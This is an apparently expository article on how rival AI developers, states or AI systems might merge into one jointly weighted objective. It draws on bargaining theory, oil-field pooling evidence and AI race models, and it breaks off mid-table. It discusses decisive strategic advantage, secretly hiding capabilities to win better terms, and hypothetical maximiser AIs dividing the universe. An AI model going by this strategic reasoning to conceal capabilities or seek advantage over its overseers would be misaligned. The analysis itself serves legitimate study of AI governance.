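Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, used an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite to show why bargaining by threat is unfair. Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, have to divide up the evenings on which each can play. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither, while Luke would prefer silence, so failing to agree would hurt Luke more. Braithwaite's analysis therefore gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same reasoning would let him play whenever he liked. Rawls concluded that an analysis based on threat advantage leaves out morality.

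An early merger removes only part of this advantage. When the odds are even, neither side can demand more on the grounds that it will be stronger. But a party that minds risk less is still in Matthew's position, because failure to agree would hurt it less. The linear party in the US–China model therefore gets three quarters of the resources with only an even chance of winning.

The veil of ignorance in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) would remove this advantage too. It hides people's conception of the good and "special psychological propensities" as well as their class, talents and strength, so they can't exploit a tolerance for risk that they don't know they have. Rival AI powers, however, know what they value and probably how much risk they will accept.

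The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* shows how much knowing one's own position can matter by comparing Rawls with John Locke. The parties to Locke's social contract start with equal political rights but know their sex, wealth and abilities. Locke assumed that most of them, including all women and all men without enough property, would give up those rights to gain the benefits of political society. Similarly, a country with a 1% chance of winning the AI race would agree to a share of little more than 0.01%, but its consent wouldn't make the terms fair in Rawls's sense.

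Rawls's 1958 paper is closer to early merger than his later book is. In the paper, the parties, who may be nations or firms as well as individuals, know their own interests. They commit firmly to principles that will bind them in future circumstances they can't foresee, so each chooses as if an enemy would assign him his place. But Rawls also assumed that the parties were equal enough in power that none could normally dominate the others, and a decisive strategic advantage would end that equality.

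#### Equal chances and known odds

The observer in Harsanyi's argument has an equal chance of being anyone in society, and so prefers the arrangement with the highest average utility. Course notes from Pomona College (2022) compare two arrangements for five people. The first gives them 10, 45, 40, 70 and 50, and the second gives them 60, 25, 30, 20 and 65. The averages are 43 and 40, so the observer would choose the first, although its worst-off person gets 10 instead of 20.

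Rawls replied that people behind the veil have no objective grounds for assuming their chances are equal. He used the maximin rule to organise his own case. This rule chooses the arrangement whose worst outcome is best, so it would favour the second.

This dispute matters less when the parties have some idea of their odds. As *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* points out, Rawls didn't think maximin was rational when the probabilities were known. A country that can roughly estimate its chance of winning can use expected utility, as both countries do in the US–China model. Rawls's doubts apply more strongly if the estimate is little better than a guess.

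A more important difference is that Harsanyi's observer might turn out to be anybody and so has a reason to care about everybody's good. Alexander's paperclip system might turn out to be the weaker side, but it can't turn out to be the thumbtack system. It accepts some thumbtacks only to protect its paperclips. Uncertainty about power therefore gives each party a reason to protect its own values, but not to be impartial between them and its rival's.

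#### A milder veil

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's argument requires much less ignorance. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, people choosing a constitution know who they are and what they want, but they can't predict whether they will be on the winning side of each later decision. Since they expect to win some and lose some, self-interest leads them to choose rules that work well for the average participant, as players might agree on the rules of a game before playing it.

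Someone who wanted a biased rule would have to predict which issues would come up and how they would turn out under different rules. The benefits of the biased rule would have to outweigh its harms on every other issue, and everyone else would have to agree to it. Buchanan and Tullock thought these conditions would seldom all hold at once.

Their veil is a better model of an early merger, because the parties know their own values and don't have to be impartial. But their people face a long series of decisions, so someone who loses one may win a later one. A contest for a decisive strategic advantage may happen only once, so the parties can't count on later wins to make up for a loss. They need some other reason to share, such as dislike of risk or the wish to avoid war.

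Buchanan and Tullock also recognised that a group that knew it was dominant would have no economic reason to accept equal rules. They thought their analysis had little relevance to a society in which one bloc had a clear advantage when the constitution was written. The US–China model gives more reason for hope, since a favourite with logarithmic utility would accept half the resources even with a 92% chance of winning. If both parties have linear utility and no war or arms spending to avoid, however, a party will reject an equal split as soon as it has any lead.

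Neither kind of uncertainty protects people who have no chance of winning. A third country sure to end up with 1 unit would accept anything more than that, and the United States and China wouldn't need its consent. People behind Rawls's or Harsanyi's veil would provide for such a country because they might turn out to live in it, but the parties to an early merger would provide for it only if they already cared about its people or if it could disrupt the deal.

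## When one side knows more than the other

In the worked example, equal weights suited both parties because neither knew who would be stronger. Each expected to net 34 by arming and 50 by merging. If one party secretly learns who would be stronger, equal weights can fail, even though merging would still spare both of them an arms race.

### How a secret undoes equal weights

Suppose party 1 has run tests that show whether it is the side with the four-to-one advantage. Party 2 knows about the tests but not the result, and thinks either result equally likely. The two then discuss merging with equal weights.

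If the tests showed that party 1 is stronger, party 1 can net 64 by arming, so it turns down 50. If they showed that it is weaker, it would net only 4 by arming, so it accepts. Party 2 can work out that its own answer matters only when party 1 accepts, which happens only when party 1 is weaker. In that case party 2 is stronger and could net 64 by arming, so it refuses. The merger fails whatever the tests showed, and each side can expect 34 instead of 50.

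When only one side knows who is stronger, each side still spends 16 in the arms race that follows, just as when both or neither know. The payoffs are therefore still 64 and 4.

Economists call this problem adverse selection. The standard example is a used-car market in which only the sellers know the quality of their cars. A price based on average quality drives away the owners of good cars, so buyers who understand this expect a bad car and won't pay that price. Similarly, equal weights attract the parties that have private reasons to expect less power.

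Party 2 may refuse even if party 1 has learned nothing, because it may suspect that party 1 knows the answer and is accepting because it knows it is weak. In the example, party 2 signs only if it thinks the chance that party 1 knows is below about 70%. An honest party 1 would find this hard to fix, since it can't easily prove that it doesn't know the answer.

Less precise knowledge does less damage. Suppose party 1's tests give it only an estimate of its chance of being stronger, and party 2 thinks every estimate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Party 1 expects 4 from arming plus 60 times that chance, so it accepts equal weights if its estimate is below about 77%. When it accepts, its estimate averages 38%, which gives party 2 a 62% chance of being stronger. Party 2 then expects 41 from arming, so it prefers the 50 it gets from equal weights. The merger fails only when party 1's estimate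 is above about 77%, which happens a little under a quarter of the time.

A party can know more than its rival without ruining the deal, provided it doesn't know too much. Risk aversion also makes a party more willing to accept the deal. In the US–China model, a country with logarithmic utility accepts half the resources until its chance of winning reaches about 92%, so it would need very strong private evidence that it would win before it refused.

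### Unequal weights and the price of a secret

Weights that favour the informed party can sometimes save the merger. If party 1 gets 65 units, it accepts the merger whatever the results of its tests. Party 2 then learns nothing from the acceptance and gets 35, more than the 34 it expects from arming. Any share for party 1 between 64 and 66 also works.

Party 1 would therefore get almost two thirds of the prize for having private information, even if that information is that it is weaker. Such terms are efficient but hardly fair, and they give both parties a reason to spend money on finding out first.

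Party 2 might not offer them anyway. Suppose it can make one final offer. If it offers 64, party 1 always accepts and party 2 keeps 36. If it offers just over 4, a weaker party 1 accepts and party 2 keeps almost 96, while a stronger party 1 refuses and party 2 gets 4 from the arms race. The low offer gives party 2 about 50 on average, so party 2 makes it, and an arms race follows half the time. Party 2 would offer 64 only if it thought party 1 was at least 65% likely to be stronger.

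In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave private information as one of his main explanations for war. He argued that because wars are costly, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it if each has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Party 2's low offer is a gamble of this kind, because seeking better terms raises the risk of conflict.

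Party 1 can't solve the problem by announcing its test results, because a weaker party 1 would make the same announcement. Secrecy can also help a party before the talks start. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews models in which states can arm in private before they bargain. In one, states that others see as weak tend to arm secretly to get better terms. In another, states prefer to hide their capabilities for the same reason, even when hiding them makes war more likely.

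If party 1 could prove its results, it would do so whenever they were good, and party 2 would take silence as a sign of weakness. Both would then know who was stronger, so they could merge with weights such as 80 and 20. They would lose the chance of equal weights but still avoid the arms race. For AI developers, proof would require some way of inspecting each other's systems, and a demonstration that convinces a rival may also teach it how to catch up.

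### When both sides expect to win

A merger can also fail because both parties are too confident, even if neither is trying to exploit a secret. Writers on war call this mutual optimism.

If a party thinks its chance of being stronger is p, it expects to net 64p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 60p, by arming. This equals 50 when p is about 77%. If each party puts its own chance above that, each demands more than 50 from a prize of 100. Their demands then add up to more than the prize, so no fixed weights, equal or unequal, can satisfy them both.

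More generally, the parties can agree as long as their estimates of their own chances of being stronger add up to no more than about 153%. Accurate estimates would add up to 100%. If one party is 90% sure that it is stronger and the other is 60% sure, they demand 58 and 40 units, which leaves 2 to spare. They can agree despite this much overconfidence because not arming saves 32 units, and each extra percentage point of confidence raises a party's demand by only 0.6 of a unit.

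Two rational parties might not stay this far apart. A party whose rival refuses even terms has evidence that the rival is confident, and it should ask whether the rival knows something it doesn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues list mutual over-optimism among the psychological explanations for conflict and treat uncertainty about a rival's capabilities separately. This suggests that mutual optimism is a bigger danger for governments than for ideally rational AIs. But even a rational party may learn little from a refusal, because it can't tell real confidence from bluffing.

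Parties that disagree about their chances could also write a bet on the outcome into the merged objective. Fixed weights rule out such a bet, and the 77% limit applies only to fixed weights.

#### When war is expensive enough

The payoff of 64 assumes that the two sides arm and then divide everything by strength, without destroying any of it. If refusing to merge led to a war that destroyed a quarter of the prize, each side would spend 12 on arms. The stronger side would get 60 of the remaining 75 units and net 48. Even a party certain that it was stronger would accept the 50 it gets from equal weights, so neither private knowledge nor overconfidence could prevent a merger on those terms.

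With a four-to-one advantage, a war would have to destroy about 22% of the prize to have this effect. With a ten-to-one advantage, the stronger side could net almost 83 without destruction, so a war would have to destroy nearly 40%. This fits a result that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite from the literature on bargaining and war, that under uncertainty, peace is guaranteed only when the combined cost of war is large enough.

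The protection is weaker if the parties can refuse to merge, arm, and then negotiate again, because a party that expects to settle then won't count the damage of a war it doesn't expect to fight. The protection is weaker still if one side might gain a decisive strategic advantage and win without much destruction.

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that Fearon's model suits technology races at all. They argue that the rewards may be so large, and the shift in power so sudden, that it makes little sense to treat the outcome as bargaining over shares. That is a good reason to doubt that the winner will share after winning. In an early merger, the parties try to agree on shares before anyone has won, so the objection applies mainly to whether the winner would keep the agreement.

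### Evidence from oil fields

Oil companies provide the closest measured case of rivals deciding whether to merge early. An American oil field often lies under land with many owners, who lease the drilling rights to different companies. Oil moves underground, and the law gave it to whoever brought it to the surface, so each company had a reason to drill fast and drain its neighbours' oil. The companies drilled far more wells than they needed and used up the natural pressure that pushes oil to the surface, which left some of the oil trapped for good.

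The companies can avoid this by pooling the field, which the industry calls unitization. One company operates the whole field, and all the companies share the field's net revenue in fixed proportions. These proportions resemble the weights in a merged objective.

Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, studied pooling in Wyoming, Oklahoma and Texas from 1948 to 1975. They found that companies didn't revise their shares after pooling began. The operator closes some wells and uses others to inject water or gas, which changes how the oil flows, so nobody can tell how much each lease would have produced alone. Similarly, once a joint successor controlled everything, neither party could show how well it would have done by itself.

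When oil companies failed to pool a field, some of their spending resembled arming. On the Slaughter field in west Texas, an attempt to pool the whole field failed and left it split into 28 areas. The companies then drilled 427 injection wells along the boundaries, at about $360,000 each. These wells were meant to keep oil from crossing between areas and weren't needed to produce it.

#### Pooling before and after drilling

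The rules differed on when companies could pool and how many had to agree. Most of Wyoming's oil was on federal land, where the government encouraged companies to pool while they were still exploring. Oklahoma and Texas allowed pooling only after companies had developed a field.

| | When companies could pool | Who had to agree | Output from fully pooled fields, 1948 | Same, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
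| Wyoming | Before drilling | A majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63% by acreage (85% until 1951) | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

Libecap and Wiggins attribute much of the difference to what companies knew when they bargained. Before drilling, every lease looked much the same, so no company could tell whether a sharing formula would help or hurt it, and all could focus on the total gain. On federal land, companies usually pooled within six months of identifying a promising formation, and shared costs and revenue according to acreage. Libecap and Wiggins describe this as bargaining behind a "veil of ignorance".

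Drilling gave each company private knowledge of its own part of the field. A well shows what the rock is like close to it, and engineers have to estimate the rest. On the Prentice field in west Texas, companies' estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. Companies also had their own production records, which rivals had reason to distrust.

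The resulting deadlock looks a lot like the failure of equal weights. A company that privately expected less from its lease than the public estimates suggested wanted to join, since its share would be based on those estimates. A company that expected more waited, hoping that later production would earn it a larger share. The most productive leases were the most likely to stay out. Small companies held out more often than large ones, which had many leases in a field and could offset losses on some with gains on others.

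Agreement became easier again late in a field's life, because production had revealed what the leases were worth. By then the companies had drilled most of the unnecessary wells and lost much of the pressure. AI rivals that settle only after an arms race has shown who is stronger could likewise agree too late to avoid much of the waste.

#### How much of the difference is due to timing

The raw percentages exaggerate the effect of early bargaining because federal policy also differed from state policy in other ways. Companies that pooled federal leases could keep them for as long as the pool lasted and were exempt from a limit on how much federal land they could lease in one state. The federal government collected royalties, so it had a reason to promote efficient production. In Texas, antitrust law effectively prohibited pooling until 1949, so the figure of zero for 1948 isn't evidence that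 bargaining failed.

Libecap and Wiggins used a regression to control for field size and depletion. They found that, on average over the period, Wyoming's policies raised the pooled share of output by about 58 percentage points compared with Texas, and Oklahoma's raised it by about 37. Oklahoma also made companies wait until after development, so early bargaining can't explain its lead over Texas. Its power to force reluctant companies to join is the more likely cause. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 51% of the agreements had less than unanimous approval.

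If compulsion had the same effect in Wyoming as in Oklahoma, timing and the other federal policies together would account for the remaining 21 points. By 1975 the gap between the two states had grown to about 45 points. These figures are rough because the states had different fields and owners.

Comparing federal fields with each other gives better evidence about timing. On older federal fields, where drilling had come first, companies would have received the same exemption from the acreage limit, but negotiations still dragged on and often broke down, as they did in Texas. Companies discovered Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, in 1917 and didn't pool it until 1939. Negotiations went smoothly only when companies pooled before drilling. The older fields might have been harder to pool for other reasons, but the exemption alone clearly wasn't enough to make negotiations go smoothly.

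Even so, the federal agreements didn't fix every company's share in advance. As drilling proved that parts of a field contained oil, the government marked them off and redrew the boundaries as companies learned more. Only leases in the proven parts shared the revenue, in proportion to their acreage. A company whose land turned out to be rich was therefore less likely to have to share with companies whose land was barren.

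The oil fields are better evidence for agreeing early on a rule than for fixing each party's weight permanently. The companies could let their shares depend on geology because drilling shows where the oil is without changing it. AI rivals would find such a rule harder to use, since by spending more they could change most of the facts that would reveal their strength.

#### The experiment, and what courts provide

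Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio (1991), in *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, ran bargaining experiments modelled on oil-field negotiations to see how information affects the shares people agree on and how often they fail to agree. They concluded that imperfect information shapes the sharing rules and undermines agreement, in line with earlier experiments by Alvin Roth and his colleagues, and used the results to reinterpret the field evidence. Because an experiment can hold fixed the leases, voting rules and politics that complicate comparisons between states, their work supports the view that information matters in its own right, though it can't show how much it matters in a real oil field.

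The main difference between the oil case and the AI case is enforcement. Courts can hold oil companies to a pooling contract, so a company that later discovers its land is unusually rich can't withdraw and drain the field for itself. Rival AI powers have no comparable court, so a party can agree to equal weights before it knows its relative power, then defect when it learns that it is stronger. Parties that expect this have less reason to sign.

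Most oil companies also had other fields, so a bad share in one wouldn't usually destroy them, but the loser of an AI race might not get another chance. This should make AI rivals more willing to insure themselves by merging, but also more afraid of an agreement they can't enforce. The oil evidence therefore supports only the claim that rivals reach agreement more easily when they know equally little. It doesn't show whether they would keep the agreement after learning more.

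### Information in models of AI races

Researchers have also used models of AI races, in which no merger takes place, to study whether rivals take more risks when they know more about each other.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

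If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ per unit cut. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain per unit is se/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so the expected loss per unit is 1/n. Setting these equal gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

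When teams know their own capabilities but not their rivals', the less capable ones take more risks to make up for their weakness. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is only slightly ahead has to give up nearly all of its precautions to keep its lead.

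For two teams, the formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, and Armstrong and colleagues find the same throughout their model. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on enmity and on how much capabilities vary. Making capabilities public is never the safer option at maximum enmity, but it can be when enmity is lower.

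Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a higher score only improves a state's odds, and a decisiveness parameter sets how much. When decisiveness is low, a state that is behind still has a fair chance of winning by luck. When it is very high, even a small lead almost guarantees victory, as in the earlier model.

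If two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually larger in their model, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead brings victory.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also question how realistic complete ignorance is. In their model, as in the 2013 model, completely ignorant states don't know even their own capabilities. Real states probably have some idea of how to build the technology, so Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower limit on what states know. Complete ignorance, the safest condition in the 2013 model, may therefore not be available.

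#### Secrecy, races and mergers

In the worked example, parties waste resources on arms, while in the race models they sacrifice safety. Neither race model includes a deal that could collapse when one side learns more, so the percentages in the table don't measure how information affects a merger.

Both still favour shared ignorance of who is stronger, but they can disagree about what to do once that ignorance is gone. In the worked example, parties that both know who is stronger can still merge on unequal terms, but if only one of them knows, that can prevent a merger. In a highly decisive race, however, publishing capabilities might make two closely matched rivals more reckless before they have agreed on anything.

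Armstrong and colleagues recognise part of this conflict. They suggest that teams might keep their knowledge private when enmity or capability is high, but add that secrecy can weaken trust and make agreements harder to reach. They also suggest reducing enmity by merging teams into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. In their model, less enmity always lowers the risk. Developers that keep their knowledge private to reduce the risk could therefore prevent a merger that would have reduced it further.

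Rivals can ease the conflict by agreeing on weights first and sharing what they know about their capabilities afterwards, when the information no longer affects their terms. This works only if the agreement will hold after the disclosure. Rivals that disclose first would need to settle quickly, before learning that they are closely matched leads them to cut their precautions.

### How uncertain relative power is

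In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were "effectively ignorant of their own AI-building capabilities", because they knew what resources and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. This is less true today. Developers can now test their systems on the research and programming tasks that would help them build better ones, and they know a good deal about what extra computing power achieves.

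How uncertain developers are about their relative power depends partly on what kind of technology advanced AI turns out to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect research capability to have more influence on who wins a race when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because it is then clearer how capability leads to success. They expect luck to matter more when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. If developers can reach superintelligence by enlarging and refining today's systems, whoever has the most chips and the best researchers may already have reason to be confident of winning. If they need a new idea, a developer that is well behind could still find it first.

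A highly decisive race gives the current leader more reason to refuse equal weights in an early merger, and making capabilities public is most dangerous in such a race. A race that depends more on luck preserves the parties' shared uncertainty for longer.

#### What rivals can see

Evidence about who leads is less of a problem for bargaining when both sides have it than when only one does. If the United States visibly has more computing power than China, both can take this into account and look for unequal weights that suit them.

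Anyone can test an AI system once it is released, but the developer has had longer to test it. The developer also knows about its own unreleased systems and failed experiments, and how much its AI is speeding up its research. Rankings of released systems can therefore show who was ahead a few months ago without showing who is ahead now. Governments can hide more than companies, particularly if they run secret military programmes.

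A party can also be ahead now without having a good chance of winning. In the worked example, a party refuses equal weights only if it is more than about 77% sure that it will be stronger. If the lead among developers changes hands every few months, the company in front has little reason to be that confident. A gap between countries may last longer, because it depends on chip factories, power stations and data centres that take years to build. So companies could still have little idea which of them will win when their governments have a much better idea which country will.

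If AI began to automate AI research, a small lead could grow faster than a rival could close it, so the frequent changes of lead in the past would be less reassuring. The leading developer would probably notice first, because it would see its own research speeding up before it released anything. It would then have the kind of private knowledge that makes a party refuse equal weights.

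## Writing one objective for two parties

Two parties that have agreed on equal weights still need an objective that a single system can pursue. The right form depends mainly on whether they share the same beliefs about the world. If they do, they can use the weighted sum used so far. If they don't, a sum with fixed weights rules out agreements that both would prefer, though some of those agreements would give them a new reason to arm.

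### What follows from shared beliefs

The weighted sum rests on a theorem from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem is separate from Harsanyi's argument about an observer with an equal chance of being anyone, and it needs no veil of ignorance. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its conditions. Each party ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the joint system, all using the same probabilities. The joint system also follows the Pareto principle. It is indifferent between two options if every party is, and it prefers an option if at least one party prefers it and no party prefers the other. Its utility function must then have the form

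W = a1·U1 + a2·U2 + b

where a1 and a2 are positive numbers and b is a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use a geometric version of the argument. A plan is efficient if no other plan would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Each plan is a point on a graph, with party 1's expected utility on one axis and party 2's on the other. Since the parties can choose between plans at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. Every efficient plan lies on the shape's outer edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

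The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a system that serves only party 1 is also efficient. Even agreed weights may not settle the outcome. If two parties value resources linearly and have equal weights, every division of 100 units gives the same total, including one that leaves party 2 with 10 units when it could expect 34 from arming. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the edge becomes curved and each pair of weights selects a single outcome.

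### Putting two utility functions on one scale

A weight has no definite meaning until the parties have agreed on a scale for each utility function. Multiplying a party's function by a positive number doesn't change the choices that party would make alone, but it can change what the merged system does.

Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share of the universe. With equal weights, the merged system gives each side half. If the paperclip system writes its function as ten times the square root, its preferences are unchanged, but the merged system now gives it 100/101 of the universe, or about 99%.

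Harsanyi later proposed choosing the utility functions so that the weights are equal. Mongin and Pivato object that the theorem doesn't justify this step, since rescaling the utility functions can make any positive weights equal.

A common remedy is to set each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, but the parties then have to agree on which outcomes to count. Suppose the thumbtack system gives 0 to having nothing, 1 to having the whole universe and −9 to some catastrophe. Counting the catastrophe makes the system's range of values ten times as wide, so after rescaling, its share of the universe matters a tenth as much. The paperclip system again gets 99% of the universe, even if the catastrophe could never happen.

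The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* distinguishes methods like this, which scale each function separately, from methods in which one function's scale depends on the others. John Nash's bargaining solution, which belongs to the second group, selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement point. Multiplying one party's function by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the selected outcome stays the same.

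However, the parties' relative strength still affects this solution through the disagreement point. In the worked example, it divides the prize 50–50 while neither party knows who is stronger, and 80–20 once both know. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, relates this kind of dependence on timing to a linearity condition, and proves that an efficient rule meeting the condition must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a sum of utilities. Parties to an early merger could use Nash's solution once, to choose the scales and weights, and then keep them.

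A shared scale still doesn't make the terms fair. According to Mongin and Pivato, the economist Amartya Sen and others objected that Harsanyi's utility functions describe which gambles people would take, not how strongly they want things or how well their lives go. The objection is a problem for the claim that equal weights treat the parties equally, but it matters less to parties that only want an efficient deal they can both accept.

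### A goal that the parties can't share

Dai found a case where a weighted sum fails even though the parties agree about every fact. One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a ruinous war or by each converting half the universe.

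Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a joint successor that maximises the sum of their utilities. If the successor would have a 95% chance of success pursuing paperclips and a 94% chance pursuing staples, it will pursue paperclips and ignore staples. The staple AI can predict this and refuse to merge. Dai argued that each AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of reaching its goal.

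Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If staples get enough extra weight to matter, the successor ignores paperclips instead. At weights of about 0.497 for paperclips and 0.503 for staples, it is indifferent between the two goals, so it would accept a coin toss between them but has no reason to prefer the toss to either goal. An agent that maximises expected utility can never value a gamble more than the best of its possible results.

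The parties can repair the deal by tossing a coin and giving the successor whichever goal wins. The paperclip AI then has a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI has 47%. The successor is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, because the coin toss is part of the agreement and not part of its objective. Critch allows for this by letting a system choose a plan at random when it starts and follow it from then on. The system must not keep switching, since a universe made half of paperclips and half of staples satisfies neither AI.

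Parties like these negotiate over odds instead of weights. If they already know which of them would probably win a war, the stronger one will want a coin biased in its favour. If they merge before they know this, they can agree on a fair coin. They avoid spending resources on arms and war but get no insurance, since each ends up with either everything it wants or nothing. They should hand over their resources before the toss, because the loser will have a strong reason to keep its share afterwards.

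The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar problem for Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. If two people need something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them. But a planner that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities has no reason to prefer the coin toss. Mongin and Pivato treat this as a challenge also to egalitarians, who have to decide whether they want equal chances or equal results.

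### Two guesses about a safe

In Dai's other case, the AIs disagree about a fact. They find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day, at $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of $1 at 2 units. Each is 90% sure that its guess at the combination is right, but their guesses differ.

Without a merger, each AI would try its own guess, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, which is more than 2. Suppose they merge into a system that averages their beliefs. The new system gives each guess a probability of about 45%, so it expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units from trying either one. That is less than 2, so it keeps its money and leaves the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

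The merged system has made a choice that neither of its creators wanted. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies a condition that forbids this. Under the condition, a group may rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one member does. The paper shows that an equal-weight averaging rule violates it.

The problem is more basic than which average to choose. Mongin and Pivato describe a theorem that Mongin proved in 1995. It applies when two people and the group they form all maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, the group follows the Pareto principle, and the two people agree on at least one comparison. Under these conditions, if the two people want different things, they must have identical beliefs.

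Part of the reason is that the group's expected utility has fewer terms than the weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. With two members and two possible states of the world, the first has two terms, one for each state, and the second has four, one for each member in each state. The four terms reduce to two for every plan only if the members share the same probabilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, or the same utility function, in which case averaging their beliefs works. Rivals in an AI race may well differ in both.

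### How the weights have to move

Critch and Russell ask which plans are efficient when each party judges the result by its own beliefs. They do not require the joint system to act on one set of beliefs with one fixed objective.

Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

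No fixed weights can produce this result. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between one third and two thirds it splits the cake, and above two thirds it gives Alice everything. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, and even if the robot uses the colour to choose between them, one person expects no more than 20.

The general rule is that, at each step, an efficient system chooses the action that maximises

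w1·P1(observations)·E1[U1] + w2·P2(observations)·E2[U2]

Here w1 and w2 are the starting weights. P1(observations) is the probability party 1's original beliefs gave to the system's observations so far, given the actions the system took. E1[U1] is the utility party 1 would expect from the action after updating its beliefs on those observations. The terms for party 2 are defined the same way.

The system uses each party's beliefs to judge what is good for that party, and it gives a party more weight the better its beliefs predicted what the system observes. Alice gave red a probability of 90% and Bob gave it 10%, so if they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, which is more than enough for her to get the whole cake.

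These shifts can become very large. Suppose party 1 gave each of ten independent events a 60% probability and party 2 gave each one 40%. If all ten happen, party 1's weight becomes about 58 times party 2's, although neither party was very confident about any of them.

The proof treats the starting weights as the odds of an imaginary coin. If it lands heads, the world works as party 1 believes and party 1's utility function is the right one to maximise, and if it lands tails, the same is true of party 2. An efficient plan is the best plan for an agent that doesn't know how the coin landed and updates the odds as evidence comes in. When the parties share the same beliefs, no observation favours either side, so the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's formula as a special case.

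Under this rule, the system can also open Dai's safe. It can spend $1 on each guess and give the contents to whichever AI was right, so each AI again expects 2.7 units.

Weights can also drift because the parties differ in patience. Suppose party 1 values each year at 90% of the year before and party 2 values it at 50%. A sum that weights them equally today gives party 1 about 19 times as much weight on events five years away. If the system reset the weights to equal every year, it would keep abandoning its plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that a system serving such parties needs rewards that depend on its history as well as its present situation.

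#### What the theorem assumes

Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This rules out the suspicion that made equal weights fail when one side had run secret tests. If Alice thinks Bob has already seen the cake, she should be wary of betting with him on its colour. Critch suggests that a party in her position might give up some of its weight in exchange for the other's information, but he doesn't say how they would make the trade.

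The two also hoped that their rule would help to prevent arms races, which was Critch's main motivation for the research. If two nations can't agree on what a jointly owned AI should do, they may race to build separate ones, which leaves each less time to make its system safe. They are more likely to share a system that lets each of them benefit from its own beliefs.

### Betting on who would have been stronger

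If two parties merge early but disagree about which of them would have become stronger, the theorem implies that an efficient contract includes a bet on it. If they can still influence the evidence that settles the bet, they have a reason to arm again. This consequence for early merger is this reference's inference, not a claim that Critch and Russell make.

This can happen even if the contract has no clause about strength, because under the general rule anything the system observes can shift the weights. Evidence that one side was ahead would favour the side that had predicted it. Nobody can observe after a merger who would have won, so the system would have to rely on signs such as computing power, test results or research speed, most of which the parties can improve by spending money.

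Suppose each party in the worked example is 75% sure that it has the four-to-one advantage. Both value resources linearly, so an efficient bet stakes the whole prize. The table compares two such bets with equal fixed weights.

| Terms | What each party expects, by its own estimate | What each gets on average, if the true odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 50 | 50 |
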